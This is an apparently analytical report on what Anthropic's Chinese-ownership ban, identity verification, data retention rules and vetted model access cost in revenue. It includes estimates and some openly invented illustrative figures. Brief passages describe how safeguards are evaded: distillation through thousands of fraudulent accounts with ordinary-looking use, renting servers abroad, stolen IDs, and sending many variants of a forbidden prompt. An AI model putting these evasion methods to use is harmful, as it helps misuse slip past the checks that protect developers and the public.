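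The clearest sign of an effect comes from Russia. Ivan Kopylov, the technical lead of the Russian company MWS AI, estimated that about 90% of active Russian Claude accounts had run into restrictions after the November update, ranging from a demand for identification to a complete block, according to Sostav's *90% россиян могли потерять доступ к Claude*. He estimated that fewer than 5% passed the identity check. Kopylov is not a neutral source, because his company has business customers who are choosing between AI models, and Sostav does not explain how he made the estimate.

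Another Russian firm, ArchiTech AI, found that the share of requests going to Chinese models rose from 15.4% to 38% between May and November 2026. Most of that period came before the November update, and some of the shift may reflect earlier enforcement, better Chinese models or lower prices. The rise also doesn't show that customers left Claude, because a customer who sends more requests to DeepSeek may still be sending as many as before to Claude.

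### Fraudulent accounts and distillation

Anthropic has also accused Chinese AI developers of using Claude on a much larger scale, through fraudulent accounts, for distillation. In February 2026 it said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 accounts, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*.

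Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* dates the letter to 10 June. Anthropic alleged that operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen AI lab had conducted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. It said the operators were targeting Claude's skill at software engineering and at long tasks that a model does largely by itself.

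Alibaba had no comment when Bloomberg reported the letter, according to Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*. The numbers and the link to Alibaba come from Anthropic, which used the same letter to ask Congress for tighter controls on chip exports and for penalties on developers that distil American models. Anthropic can see its own traffic, so its count of exchanges is probably reliable. Tying fraudulent accounts to a particular company is harder, and outsiders can't check how Anthropic did it.

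Such a campaign is hard to catch partly because each account's average use looks ordinary. The 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days come to 640,000 a day, or about 26 a day for each of the 25,000 accounts, which a busy programmer might match. To detect the campaign, Anthropic would have had to notice what the accounts had in common.

The ownership rule does little to stop operators who use false identities, because they will also invent acceptable owners. Anthropic's terms already forbid customers of any nationality from training a competing model on Claude, and its regional block already excluded Alibaba's offices in China. The rule removes only companies that buy under their own names and obey it.

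Lawmakers have tried to add government penalties such as sanctions, which could hurt a company like Alibaba in ways that losing some Claude accounts cannot. When the letter became public, Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim were planning an amendment to the annual defence bill that would blacklist or sanction Chinese firms found to be improperly using the output of American models to train rivals. The House was considering a related bill. Eastland could not say whether the Senate amendment had enough support.

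### Which excluded customers still pay?

Each of these routes has a different effect on Anthropic's revenue, so it matters which one an excluded customer takes.

A company that moves to the cloud channel still pays the full price. Anthropic books cloud sales gross, so its reported sales don't fall, but its profit falls by the cloud company's fee. OpenAI, by contrast, lost most of the revenue when a Chinese customer moved to Azure.

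Engineers with personal subscriptions pay a fixed monthly fee, so those who used to work through an API account that charged per token may now use Claude just as much and pay less. Relay services also pay Anthropic for the accounts they use, but an operator who shares one subscription among many people pays only one fee.

The distillation campaigns probably brought in little revenue. If the Alibaba-linked accounts paid an average of 10 cents per exchange, their 28.8 million exchanges would have earned Anthropic about $2.9 million. Even at a dollar each, a high price for most requests, they would have earned $28.8 million, about 0.25% of Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026. Any large loss from the campaign would come later, from customers who choose a cheaper Chinese model trained on Claude's outputs.

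Suppose a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary was spending $10 million a year on Claude when the ownership rule came in. After the ban, it spends $4 million of that on Claude through a cloud company, $1 million on Claude subscriptions for staff and $5 million with another developer. Anthropic loses $5 million a year. If Anthropic later persuades the cloud company to close the account and the subsidiary takes that spending elsewhere too, the loss rises to $9 million a year.

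The loss therefore depends on enforcement as much as on the announcement. Anthropic may have lost only part of this business in the autumn of 2025 and more during 2026, as it improved its detection. An Anthropic executive gave the Financial Times an estimate of "low hundreds of millions of dollars" on the day of the announcement, before anyone could know when the revenue would stop, or whether it would.

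The prospectus has the best figure for revenue from customers who broke the rules. 袁 reports that between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have violated its usage policy or commercial terms. That is roughly $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion of about $33 billion.

Yuan thinks that users in China account for a considerable part of the figure, but gives no breakdown. The figure overstates Chinese circumvention because it includes customers from anywhere who broke any of the rules, such as those on fraud or resale. It also understates it by leaving out every Chinese-controlled customer that Anthropic had not caught. Without knowing the size of either error, we can't use the figure as an upper or a lower limit.

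It does show that Anthropic earned a substantial amount from customers it did not want. If Anthropic finds and removes such customers sooner in future, it will give up the kind of revenue that appears in its 2026 accounts, and growth in sales to other customers may hide the loss.

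## How much revenue did the Chinese-ownership ban cost Anthropic?

Anthropic has estimated the cost of its ownership rule three times, each time in the hundreds of millions of dollars. An unnamed executive gave the first figure to the Financial Times when the company announced the rule in September 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the other two in February and June 2026. All three figures come from inside the company, and the news stories that repeat them add no evidence.

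### Who gave the figure, and to whom

The executive said the effect on revenue would be in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The executive had reasons to overstate or understate this forecast. A larger figure would make the policy look more serious but could alarm investors, and Anthropic had announced a $13 billion funding round the same week, as TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported.

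Amodei's February figure comes from a public statement about a dispute with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The department would sign contracts only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to force the company to drop its safeguards.

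Amodei answered with a list of things Anthropic had done for American security, including that it "chose to forgo several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off Chinese firms. The government was threatening to call Anthropic a security risk, so a larger figure would strengthen its defence.

Amodei repeated the sum to Bloomberg in June 2026, adding that at the time of the ban it had been "a significant fraction of our revenue", according to TweakTown's *Anthropic says blocking China from Claude cost it hundreds of millions*. He again offered the cost as proof of sincerity: "We put our money where our mouth is on China." TweakTown dates the ban to February 2026, apparently confusing it with his statement about the ban. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the actual ban and February 2026, so the same sum would have been a much smaller fraction of revenue by then.

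The wording changed from "low hundreds of millions" in September, which suggests $100 million to $300 million, to "several hundred million" in February, which suggests $300 million or more. Amodei may have had better data by February, since Anthropic had been applying the rule for months. He may also have made the same estimate sound larger to an audience he needed to impress.

Amodei also changed his description of the customers, to "firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party", some of which the department lists as Chinese Military Companies. The ownership rule excludes any company under Chinese control, whether or not it has ties to the party. If he counted only party-linked firms, the whole ban cost more than he said. More probably, he meant the same customers and described them in more alarming terms.

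### Anthropic's revenue before and after the ban

Anthropic was growing so fast that the relative size of a few hundred million dollars depends on when it is measured. When the executive spoke, outsiders had only Anthropic's run rate for comparison. It had passed $5 billion by August 2025, up from about $1 billion at the start of the year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025).

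The prospectus of October 2026 and its amendment of 2 November added figures for booked revenue. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) gives the annual totals in the next table. For 2025, The Business Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* gives the first quarter, ANI's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) the second, and ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) the third. The two figures marked with an asterisk are totals for longer periods minus the known quarters.

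| Period | Booked revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41m |
| 2024 | $386m |
| 2025, first quarter | $376m |
| 2025, second quarter | $787m |
| 2025, third quarter | $1.38bn |
| 2025, fourth quarter | about $2.0bn* |
| 2026, first quarter | $4.73bn* |
| 2026, second quarter | $11.56bn |
| 2026, third quarter | $16.96bn |

Outsiders cannot identify the ban's effect in Anthropic's revenue figures. The ban took effect near the end of the third quarter of 2025, and revenue rose by more than $600 million in the next quarter. A loss of $100 million to $300 million a year is only $25 million to $75 million a quarter.

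Growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Enforcement may have contributed, because Anthropic tightened its checks on users in August and September, according to Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026). But other causes are better documented. New model prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also blames stronger competition from OpenAI and several Claude models that users disliked, and mentions claims that demand dips in the summer.

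### What the executive might have meant

No version of the figure includes the period it covers. Neither the executive nor Amodei said whether it was a run rate or booked revenue, or whether it included the growth Anthropic could have expected from these customers. Depending on the answers, $100 million to $300 million could mean that the excluded customers were much more or much less important to Anthropic.

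| Possible meaning of "$100m to $300m" | Revenue to compare it with | Excluded customers' share |
|---|---|---|
| A year's spending at the rate of August 2025 | $5bn run rate | 2% to 6% |
| Sales lost between the ban and the end of 2025 | about $2.5bn | 4% to 12% |
| Sales lost from October 2025 to September 2026, with growth | about $35.3bn | 0.3% to 0.9% |

The first reading is the most natural, because the executive could have added up what the affected accounts were paying and stated it as a yearly amount. It also fits Amodei's remark to Bloomberg, in which he compared the sum with Anthropic's revenue at the time of the ban. Under the third reading, the executive would have had to foresee that revenue would grow about twelvefold in a year.

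Amodei's February figure could also be a running total of the revenue lost since the ban. Anthropic booked roughly $5 billion between the ban and his statement of 26 February 2026. If the excluded customers would have supplied 2% to 6% of that, Anthropic had already lost $100 million to $300 million in less than six months. These figures don't establish whether he meant this total or a year's spending at the old rate.

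It is also unclear whether the estimate covers customers who bought Claude through cloud companies. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and collected the payments, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), so Anthropic may not have known who owned some of those customers. If the executive counted only accounts held directly with Anthropic, and the excluded customers used the cloud channel as much as everyone else did, the full amount would have been nearly twice as large, about $190 million to $570 million a year. This could explain the higher figure in February, but nothing Anthropic has published confirms it.

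On the first reading, the ban removed 2% to 6% of Anthropic's revenue. That is a noticeable loss, but Amodei's phrase "a significant fraction" is generous unless the loss was at or above the top of that range. A $500 million loss would have been 10% of revenue. The phrase fits 2024 much better, when Anthropic booked $386 million all year.

Growth soon made up for the lost revenue. Anthropic's run rate rose from about $5 billion in August 2025 to $9 billion at the end of the year, an average increase of roughly $33 million a day. At that pace, Anthropic added the $100 million to $300 million that the executive expected the ban to cost in three to nine days. Annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026, calculated as four times the quarterly total, was $67.8 billion. The expected loss equals 0.1% to 0.4% of that amount.

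### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus is a natural place to look for a better figure, because a company can be sued for misleading investors in one, but no such figure has surfaced. Zhou's list of China-related disclosures from the 26 October filing includes no estimate of what the ownership rule cost. Zhou published the list two days after Anthropic filed the document, which is hundreds of pages long, so the filing may still contain one. EconoTimes and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) also mention no such estimate in their accounts of the November amendment.

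Zhou also lists Anthropic's warning that the US government might restrict sales to customers linked to China. That warning is only about possible future restrictions, so investors would not learn from it how much business Anthropic has already turned away.

Anthropic may have left the number out of its prospectus for innocent reasons. A yearly loss of 0.1% to 0.4% of current revenue is too small to matter to most investors. Anthropic also has less reason to advertise the sacrifice now, when it is selling shares, than it did in February, when it was defending its loyalty. Mowshowitz argues that throughout the prospectus, Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

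Revenue by region would help only a little in estimating the loss, because Anthropic does not officially sell in China and a Chinese group's spending would appear under whichever country its subsidiary used, such as Singapore or the United States. The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025, Reuters reported from a copy of the confidential filing.

The split allows a rough plausibility check. If it was the same in August 2025, customers outside the United States were paying Anthropic about $1.7 billion a year. If all the excluded Chinese-controlled companies were among those customers, they made up 6% to 18% of foreign sales. The upper end is high, but possible for a product popular with programmers, especially if a few large groups accounted for most of the excluded revenue.

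Anthropic received 5% to 7% of its revenue from customers later found to have broken its rules, so that money is not part of the ban's cost. A violator's payments count as revenue until the company cuts off the account, according to Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026).

Sostav says the violations include reselling access and using Claude in unsupported countries, while Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) says they probably include AI developers training models on Claude's answers. Some of the revenue from these violations must have come from companies covered by the ownership rule, since the Financial Times found such companies using Claude in July. In that case, Anthropic was still receiving part of the revenue in 2026 that Amodei said it had given up.

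### If the excluded customers had grown too

A fixed sum doesn't account for how much more Anthropic's other customers went on to spend. If the excluded customers had kept their August 2025 share of revenue, between 2% and 6%, they would have paid Anthropic $0.34 billion to $1.02 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Over the four quarters from October 2025 to September 2026, when Anthropic booked about $35.3 billion, they would have paid $0.71 billion to $2.12 billion, about seven times the executive's original figure.

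A second method uses net revenue retention, which compares what a company's customers from a year ago spend now with what they spent then, counting those who left as zero. Anthropic's was about 900% in September 2026, according to ANI, meaning those customers were spending about nine times as much. If the excluded customers' spending had grown at the same rate, their $100 million to $300 million a year would have become $0.9 billion to $2.7 billion, or $0.23 billion to $0.68 billion in the third quarter. This is about a third less than the first method gives, because the first also credits the excluded group with a share of the growth from new customers. The second method is better for companies that were already buying, but it omits Chinese-controlled companies that would have started later without the ban.

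Both methods assume that the excluded customers would have behaved like the average customer. That may be wrong because a few very large buyers supply much of Anthropic's revenue. Five customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. Twenty companies each spending $10 million a year would add up to $200 million. If two or three of those had built a popular product on Claude, the loss could be far larger than either method suggests, and if most had stayed at $10 million, it would be far smaller.

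The calculations also assume that sales to these customers would have stayed legal, which the US export restrictions of June 2026 make less certain.

### Did Chinese groups want Claude at all?

Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who focuses on the AI industry and has worked for 15 years at international law firms in China, told the news agency AFP in September 2025 that the ban's "immediate commercial effect may be modest". His reasons, as quoted by TRT World, were that American AI companies already faced barriers in the Chinese market and that the affected groups had been choosing AI developed in China.

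The first reason has limited force, because Anthropic aimed the rule mainly at subsidiaries outside China, where neither its regional block nor China's firewall applied. The second is stronger, because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all develop their own models, and earlier in 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released a chatbot that matched leading American systems, apparently at a fraction of the cost.

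Cook's view is compatible with the executive's figure. Excluding a Chinese group that used only Alibaba's models cost Anthropic nothing at first, because that group wasn't a paying customer. The executive was estimating the loss from groups that had chosen Claude anyway. Most people would call a loss of 2% to 6% of revenue modest, particularly at a company whose revenue grew by that much every week or two.

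The disagreement is about what Chinese groups would have done without the ban. If they had moved steadily to domestic models, their share of Anthropic's revenue would have shrunk anyway, and the calculation that holds the share constant would be much too high. Evidence from 2026 suggests that at least some of them would have kept using Claude. ByteDance and Ant Financial both paid for staff to use it, although they could have told their programmers to use a Chinese model.

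ByteDance's yearly spending on Microsoft's services, largely to use OpenAI's models, was also several times what the executive expected Anthropic to lose from all excluded customers combined. We can't tell from one company's purchases what the others would have done, and ByteDance may have needed the models for its business outside China. But it spent heavily on American models even though it had its own. So Cook was probably right about the first months, but his reasoning gives less support to a low estimate for the following year.

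### Scarce capacity and thin margins

If Anthropic was short of computing capacity in September 2025, as it says it has always been, it could have recovered almost all the lost revenue by selling the capacity freed by the ban to other customers. Its rapid growth in the following months is consistent with this, but also with Anthropic having had enough capacity, in which case it could have grown faster without the ban.

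Anthropic reserves most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance and buys more expensive short-term capacity when demand or research needs exceed that supply, according to EconoTimes. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, one of the main reasons for its $567 million operating loss, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). It spent about $10 billion in total on computing and infrastructure that quarter.

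These purchases weaken the argument that refusing customers cost Anthropic nothing. A company with fixed capacity has to turn away one buyer to serve another, but a company that can buy more at a higher price can serve both, as long as the second buyer still pays more than the extra capacity costs. Anthropic kept about 85% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers in that quarter, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*. If short-term capacity cost twice the average, serving the excluded customers would have taken 30 cents of each dollar they paid instead of 15. Anthropic would have kept the other 70 cents, so it would have wanted the business if it could find the chips.

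Business Standard also gives a compute margin of more than 40%, the share of revenue left after all of Anthropic's computing costs, including research. That margin is less useful here because losing a customer such as a Singapore subsidiary does not reduce the cost of training Anthropic's next model.

The ban cost Anthropic little profit at first. Anthropic kept an estimated 12 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025, so losing $100 million to $300 million of yearly revenue meant losing $12 million to $36 million of profit, or $2 million to $6 million after partner fees and marketing. Margins were probably improving by September, so these figures may be somewhat low. A year later, at an 85% margin, the excluded customers would have brought in $290 million to $860 million of profit in a single quarter if they had kept their share of revenue, before the extra cost of short-term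 capacity.

The revenue Anthropic gave up in 2025 would therefore have earned it almost no profit, and those customers were valuable mostly for the business they would have brought later. It is unclear whether the stated costs include any of that later business.

The next table starts from the estimate of $0.71 billion to $2.12 billion, which assumes that the excluded customers kept their share. It then corrects revenue in the four quarters after the ban for continued use by excluded customers and resale of freed capacity. The percentages are invented.

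| Illustrative case | Spending that continues despite the ban | Freed capacity resold | Forgone revenue, October 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 0% | 0% | $0.71bn to $2.12bn |
| Moderate corrections | 30% | 50% | $0.25bn to $0.74bn |
| Heavy corrections | 60% | 80% | $0.06bn to $0.17bn |

The case without corrections is too high, because the Financial Times found excluded companies still using Claude ten months after the ban. Heavy corrections look too severe for 2026, when Anthropic was paying a premium to expand its capacity. The moderate case matches Amodei's "several hundred million dollars" only because it multiplies the executive's figure by seven for growth and then removes about two-thirds of the result using invented percentages. If Chinese groups had also shifted work to domestic models, as Cook's reasoning suggests, all three amounts would be lower.

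## Does identity verification drive customers away?

Anthropic used its ownership rule to turn away companies it did not want as customers. A developer that checks identities can also lose customers it wants, because their passports have expired, their phone cameras are broken or they don't want to send a photo of their face to a company they have never heard of. OpenAI's checks are the best documented. They began in April 2025 with a status for API customers called Verified Organization. An organisation here is the billing account, which may belong to a large company or to one programmer working alone.

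### What OpenAI asks for

A developer described OpenAI's identity verification in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI required a payment method on file, even from a customer with prepaid credits, and then sent the developer to Persona, an outside company that checks identities. Persona required a live photo of a government ID and would not accept an uploaded file. According to the thread, Persona typically compares the details on the ID with official databases, asks for a selfie, and checks that the selfie shows a live person whose face matches the ID.

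Singh (2025), in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*, reported that the ID had to come from a country where OpenAI supports its API, that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and that some organisations would not qualify. Those that could not verify kept access to the models they already had, and OpenAI said it might later open the newer models to everyone.

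OpenAI's restrictions on unverified customers depended on their usage tier, a rank from 1 to 5 that OpenAI assigns largely by how much a customer has paid. According to the forum thread, unverified customers in tiers 1 to 3 could not use o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's newest reasoning models at the time. Those in tiers 4 and 5 could use the models but could not receive summaries of their reasoning. No unverified customer could stream o3's answers, which means receiving them piece by piece as the model writes them. OpenAI soon required verification for gpt-image-1, its new image generator, as well.

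The current rules are in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a help page that the company last updated in October 2026.

| | April 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom OpenAI checks | A person acting for the organisation | The business, the person or both, depending on the product |
| What the customer shows | Government ID and selfie | Government ID, plus a selfie if asked; for business checks, legal name, address and, if asked, a tax or registration number and official documents |
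| Use of one ID | One organisation every 90 days | One account or organisation |
| What requires the check | o3 and o4-mini for lower tiers, some features for all, then gpt-image-1 | "Certain" products, features, models or programmes, which OpenAI does not name |
| If the customer fails | Keeps existing models | Keeps existing access |

The stricter limit on IDs matters most to freelancers. Under the 2025 rule, a programmer who built software for several clients could verify about four of the clients' organisations a year. The current rule, read literally, allows one, and OpenAI warns that it may block people who try to verify more. Each client can still have one of its own staff do the check, but the freelancer has to ask for it.

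Passing the identity check may also not be enough, because some products need a separate review. Approval for one product does not necessarily carry over to another.

### Whom OpenAI wanted to stop

OpenAI said a small minority of developers used its API in breach of its usage policies, and that it was adding the check "to mitigate unsafe use of AI". Outsiders suspected the check was also aimed at Chinese competitors. Singh pointed to a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had improperly taken large amounts of data through the API in late 2024. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, the research firm Forrester expected the reasons to include blocking developers from "rogue" countries, preventing intellectual property theft and tying each developer to one client.

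These are guesses, but they fit how the check works. Renting a server abroad was enough to get past the 2024 regional block, but it doesn't help with a passport check. The limit on IDs also makes mass fraud more expensive. An operator who wanted 25,000 accounts, about the number Anthropic attributed to an Alibaba-linked campaign, would need 25,000 different IDs under OpenAI's current rule. Stolen or rented documents would still work if the face matched or the operator could fool the camera.

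It is less clear that the check excludes Chinese citizens as such. Singh reports that OpenAI accepted IDs from over 200 countries, more than the 188 places on its API list. OpenAI may count territories differently in the two lists or accept documents from some places where it doesn't sell.

If the check did remove customers who were evading the regional block, the revenue lost from them is a cost of that block, which OpenAI was now enforcing better. Only revenue lost from eligible customers is a cost of identity verification itself.

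### How eligible customers get lost

Some eligible customers cannot pass verification. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, customers in tier 5, the highest tier, described failing repeatedly, including one who tried ten times. OpenAI's support staff replied that verification could fail even with a valid ID if the organisation had triggered an "integrity flag", and that tier 5 customers had no guarantee of passing. Some organisations in tiers 4 and 5 did not need to verify because OpenAI had put them in trusted groups, based on factors such as account age and billing history.

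Other customers are delayed. Several developers reported that their link to Persona had expired and that OpenAI's refresh button kept producing the same dead link. One had verified a personal account first and then could not verify the business account they needed. OpenAI advised trying another ID or waiting 90 days. Another customer complained of months of failed attempts and weeks without a reply from support, and blamed Persona for rejecting an ID photo because the holder had aged 12 years since it was taken. OpenAI looked up the account and found that it had approved the customer on 11 August. One poster said that "days matter" to small businesses trying to be first with a new use of a model, so OpenAI could lose the whole project if verification takes months.

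Some customers may refuse on principle. The developer who wrote the walkthrough objected to Persona's terms, which covered birth date, marital status, facial biometrics and tax forms. A user in the same thread argued that the check broke an Oregon law on scanning driving licences. The law as quoted lets a business scan a licence to verify a customer who isn't paying cash, but forbids storing the data.

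An AI company loses the most revenue from customers who move all their work to a rival. A solo developer trying to start a company wrote that the ID requirement, on top of other problems with the API, had put them in "risk mgmt mode" and that they would now make sure they had alternatives to OpenAI. The developer did not say they had left OpenAI.

The threads are good evidence that the process failed for some willing, paying customers in 2025 and that OpenAI's staff knew about it, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. People who verified in five minutes had little reason to post, and some who refused probably closed the page and never mentioned it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many customers tried to verify.

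The failure rate alone wouldn't show whether verification drives customers away. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI asks 10,000 eligible organisations to verify. Without this requirement, each would have spent $1,000 over the next year on models that require verification and $2,000 on other OpenAI models.

| Invented outcome | Organisations | Revenue lost from each | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
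| Verify at once | 8,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Verify after three months | 1,000 | $250 | $0.25m |
| Never verify; spend $600 more on OpenAI's older models instead | 500 | $400 | $0.20m |
| Never verify; move everything to a rival | 500 | $3,000 | $1.50m |

OpenAI loses $1.95 million of the $30 million, or 6.5%. The 5% of organisations that leave altogether account for more than three-quarters of the loss. That group is probably small because OpenAI lets customers who fail verification keep their existing access, so many have no immediate reason to leave. They will have more reason to leave as the older models fall behind.

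### Anthropic, Google and xAI

By June 2026 Anthropic was checking identities too. It says in *Identity verification on Claude* that it is introducing checks for "a few use cases", and that users may see a request when they try certain capabilities or during routine account checks. It also uses Persona and asks for a physical ID and sometimes a live selfie. A user who fails gets several attempts and can then ask Anthropic for help. Anthropic may still ban the account after the check, for instance if the user created it in an unsupported location, so a user in China has little to gain by cooperating.

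Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has let it ask users of Claude Free, Pro and Max to prove their age or identity. The policy does not apply to the Team and Enterprise plans or to the API, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026). It did not specify what would trigger a check or what would happen to users who refused. Anthropic spokesman Michael Aciman said the policy concerned a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

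If Anthropic would otherwise have banned a flagged user, an ID check can only save revenue, though probably not much. Anthropic restored 42,000 accounts on appeal in the first half of 2026. If each had been paying $20 a month, losing them all for the six months would have cost about $5 million, or 0.03% of revenue.

Not verifying identities once cost Anthropic far more. The export order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from its two strongest models, and Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. If it had verified its users, it could have kept selling to at least some American customers, although American companies would have had to keep their own foreign staff off the models.

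Forecasts about the consumer checks are more pessimistic. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicts some "user frustration and attrition", and Techzine thinks the checks could slow Claude's adoption, but neither offers a measurement. SC Media notes that users had already criticised Persona over its data retention and its ties to the investor Peter Thiel, who also holds a stake in Anthropic.

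Even a bad reaction from consumers would affect only a limited part of Anthropic's revenue, because most of it comes from businesses that pay by use. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that differences in verification between access channels may limit its ability to keep malicious users out, NDTV Profit reported. A programmer who refuses to show ID for a personal subscription may therefore be able to buy the same model through Amazon. Anthropic would lose only Amazon's fee on that sale, but it would know less about the buyer.

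Google's and xAI's requirements are less clear. Neither is known for a general ID requirement on its API, but either could check selected accounts without announcing it. If they don't check, they are the obvious alternatives for customers who refuse OpenAI's verification, as is Anthropic's API. A customer who objects to Persona in particular and switches from ChatGPT to a Claude subscription would face Persona again if Anthropic flagged the account.

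### What Anthropic says about data retention

Anthropic has come closer to admitting that a different safeguard, storing customers' data, costs it sales. Some businesses buy Claude on *zero data retention* terms, which means Anthropic does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic refused to sell its strongest class of models on those terms. This class includes Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the more widely sold version with extra safeguards. Anthropic would keep prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform, including the cloud companies' own, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026).

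The reason was that some attacks only show up across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and each looks harmless or accidental by itself. Customers could keep zero retention for older models, so a company that objected could remain a customer without buying the newest ones.

Many enterprise customers disliked Anthropic's data retention rule, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Anthropic listed the rule as a business risk in its prospectus (p. 49, according to Mowshowitz), particularly if other developers offered zero retention, and OpenAI announced such an offer in August. Mowshowitz counts the rule among the likely causes of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter.

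A risk factor describes what might happen, not how many customers left, and companies have legal reasons to include as many as they can think of. Anthropic's later behaviour is better evidence. In November it began letting business customers keep the 30 days of data on their own servers, with Anthropic's automated systems making occasional short checks for signs of cyberattacks. Anthropic had to build a new system for this, which suggests it thought the sales at risk were worth more than the expense.

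The size of that risk can't be used to estimate the risk from identity checks, because the retention rule affected businesses, some of them very large, while Anthropic's ID checks mainly affect individuals.

### The missing numbers

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a figure for sign-ups or revenue lost to identity verification. Anthropic's prospectus counts more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That count excludes anyone who gave up at the ID form before paying. The company's net revenue retention does reflect customers who left, but it doesn't separate those who left over verification from those who left over price or quality.

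A usable estimate would need the number of customers asked to verify, and how many of them passed, failed or gave up. It would also need each group's spending before and after the request, compared with the spending of similar customers who were never asked. Without that comparison, a developer can't separate people who left because of the check from people who would have left anyway.

OpenAI may have had such a comparison group in 2025. It let some organisations in tiers 4 and 5 use o3 without verifying, so it could have compared those that barely qualified for the exemption with those that barely missed it. The two groups would still differ somewhat, since OpenAI chose which organisations to exempt partly on billing history. Introducing the check for randomly chosen accounts first would give a more reliable answer, but it would let some misuse continue for a few more weeks.

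## What does it cost to withhold the strongest models from most customers?

Customers who pass an identity check can usually buy a model, but under vetted access the developer also decides whether they have a good enough reason to want it. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all limited their strongest models, or the most dangerous features of those models, to approved customers. None of them appears to have published how much revenue this cost them.

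### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a guide for developers. It offered the model only through Project Glasswing, a programme that gave maintainers of important software a head start in finding and fixing flaws in their code. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, and more than 40 other organisations got access.

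Participants paid $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which is less than it earned on an average day in the second quarter. With these credits, some participants may have paid nothing for months.

Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. By September, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 a year. Even if every Glasswing member was one of these customers, the programme reached fewer than one in fifty of them.

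Everyone else had Anthropic's Opus models instead, first Opus 4.7 and then Opus 4.8. WaveSpeedAI's *Mythos Pricing and Access*, a vendor's guide for business customers, lists Opus 4.8 at $5 and $25 per million tokens, a fifth of the Glasswing rate.

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on one new model. It sold Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards and offered Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 passes requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Pulls Back Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Models* (2026). Each product cost $10 and $50, the business magazine Inc. Russia reported. Most customers had waited nine weeks for a model of this class, then paid 60% less than the earlier Glasswing rate.

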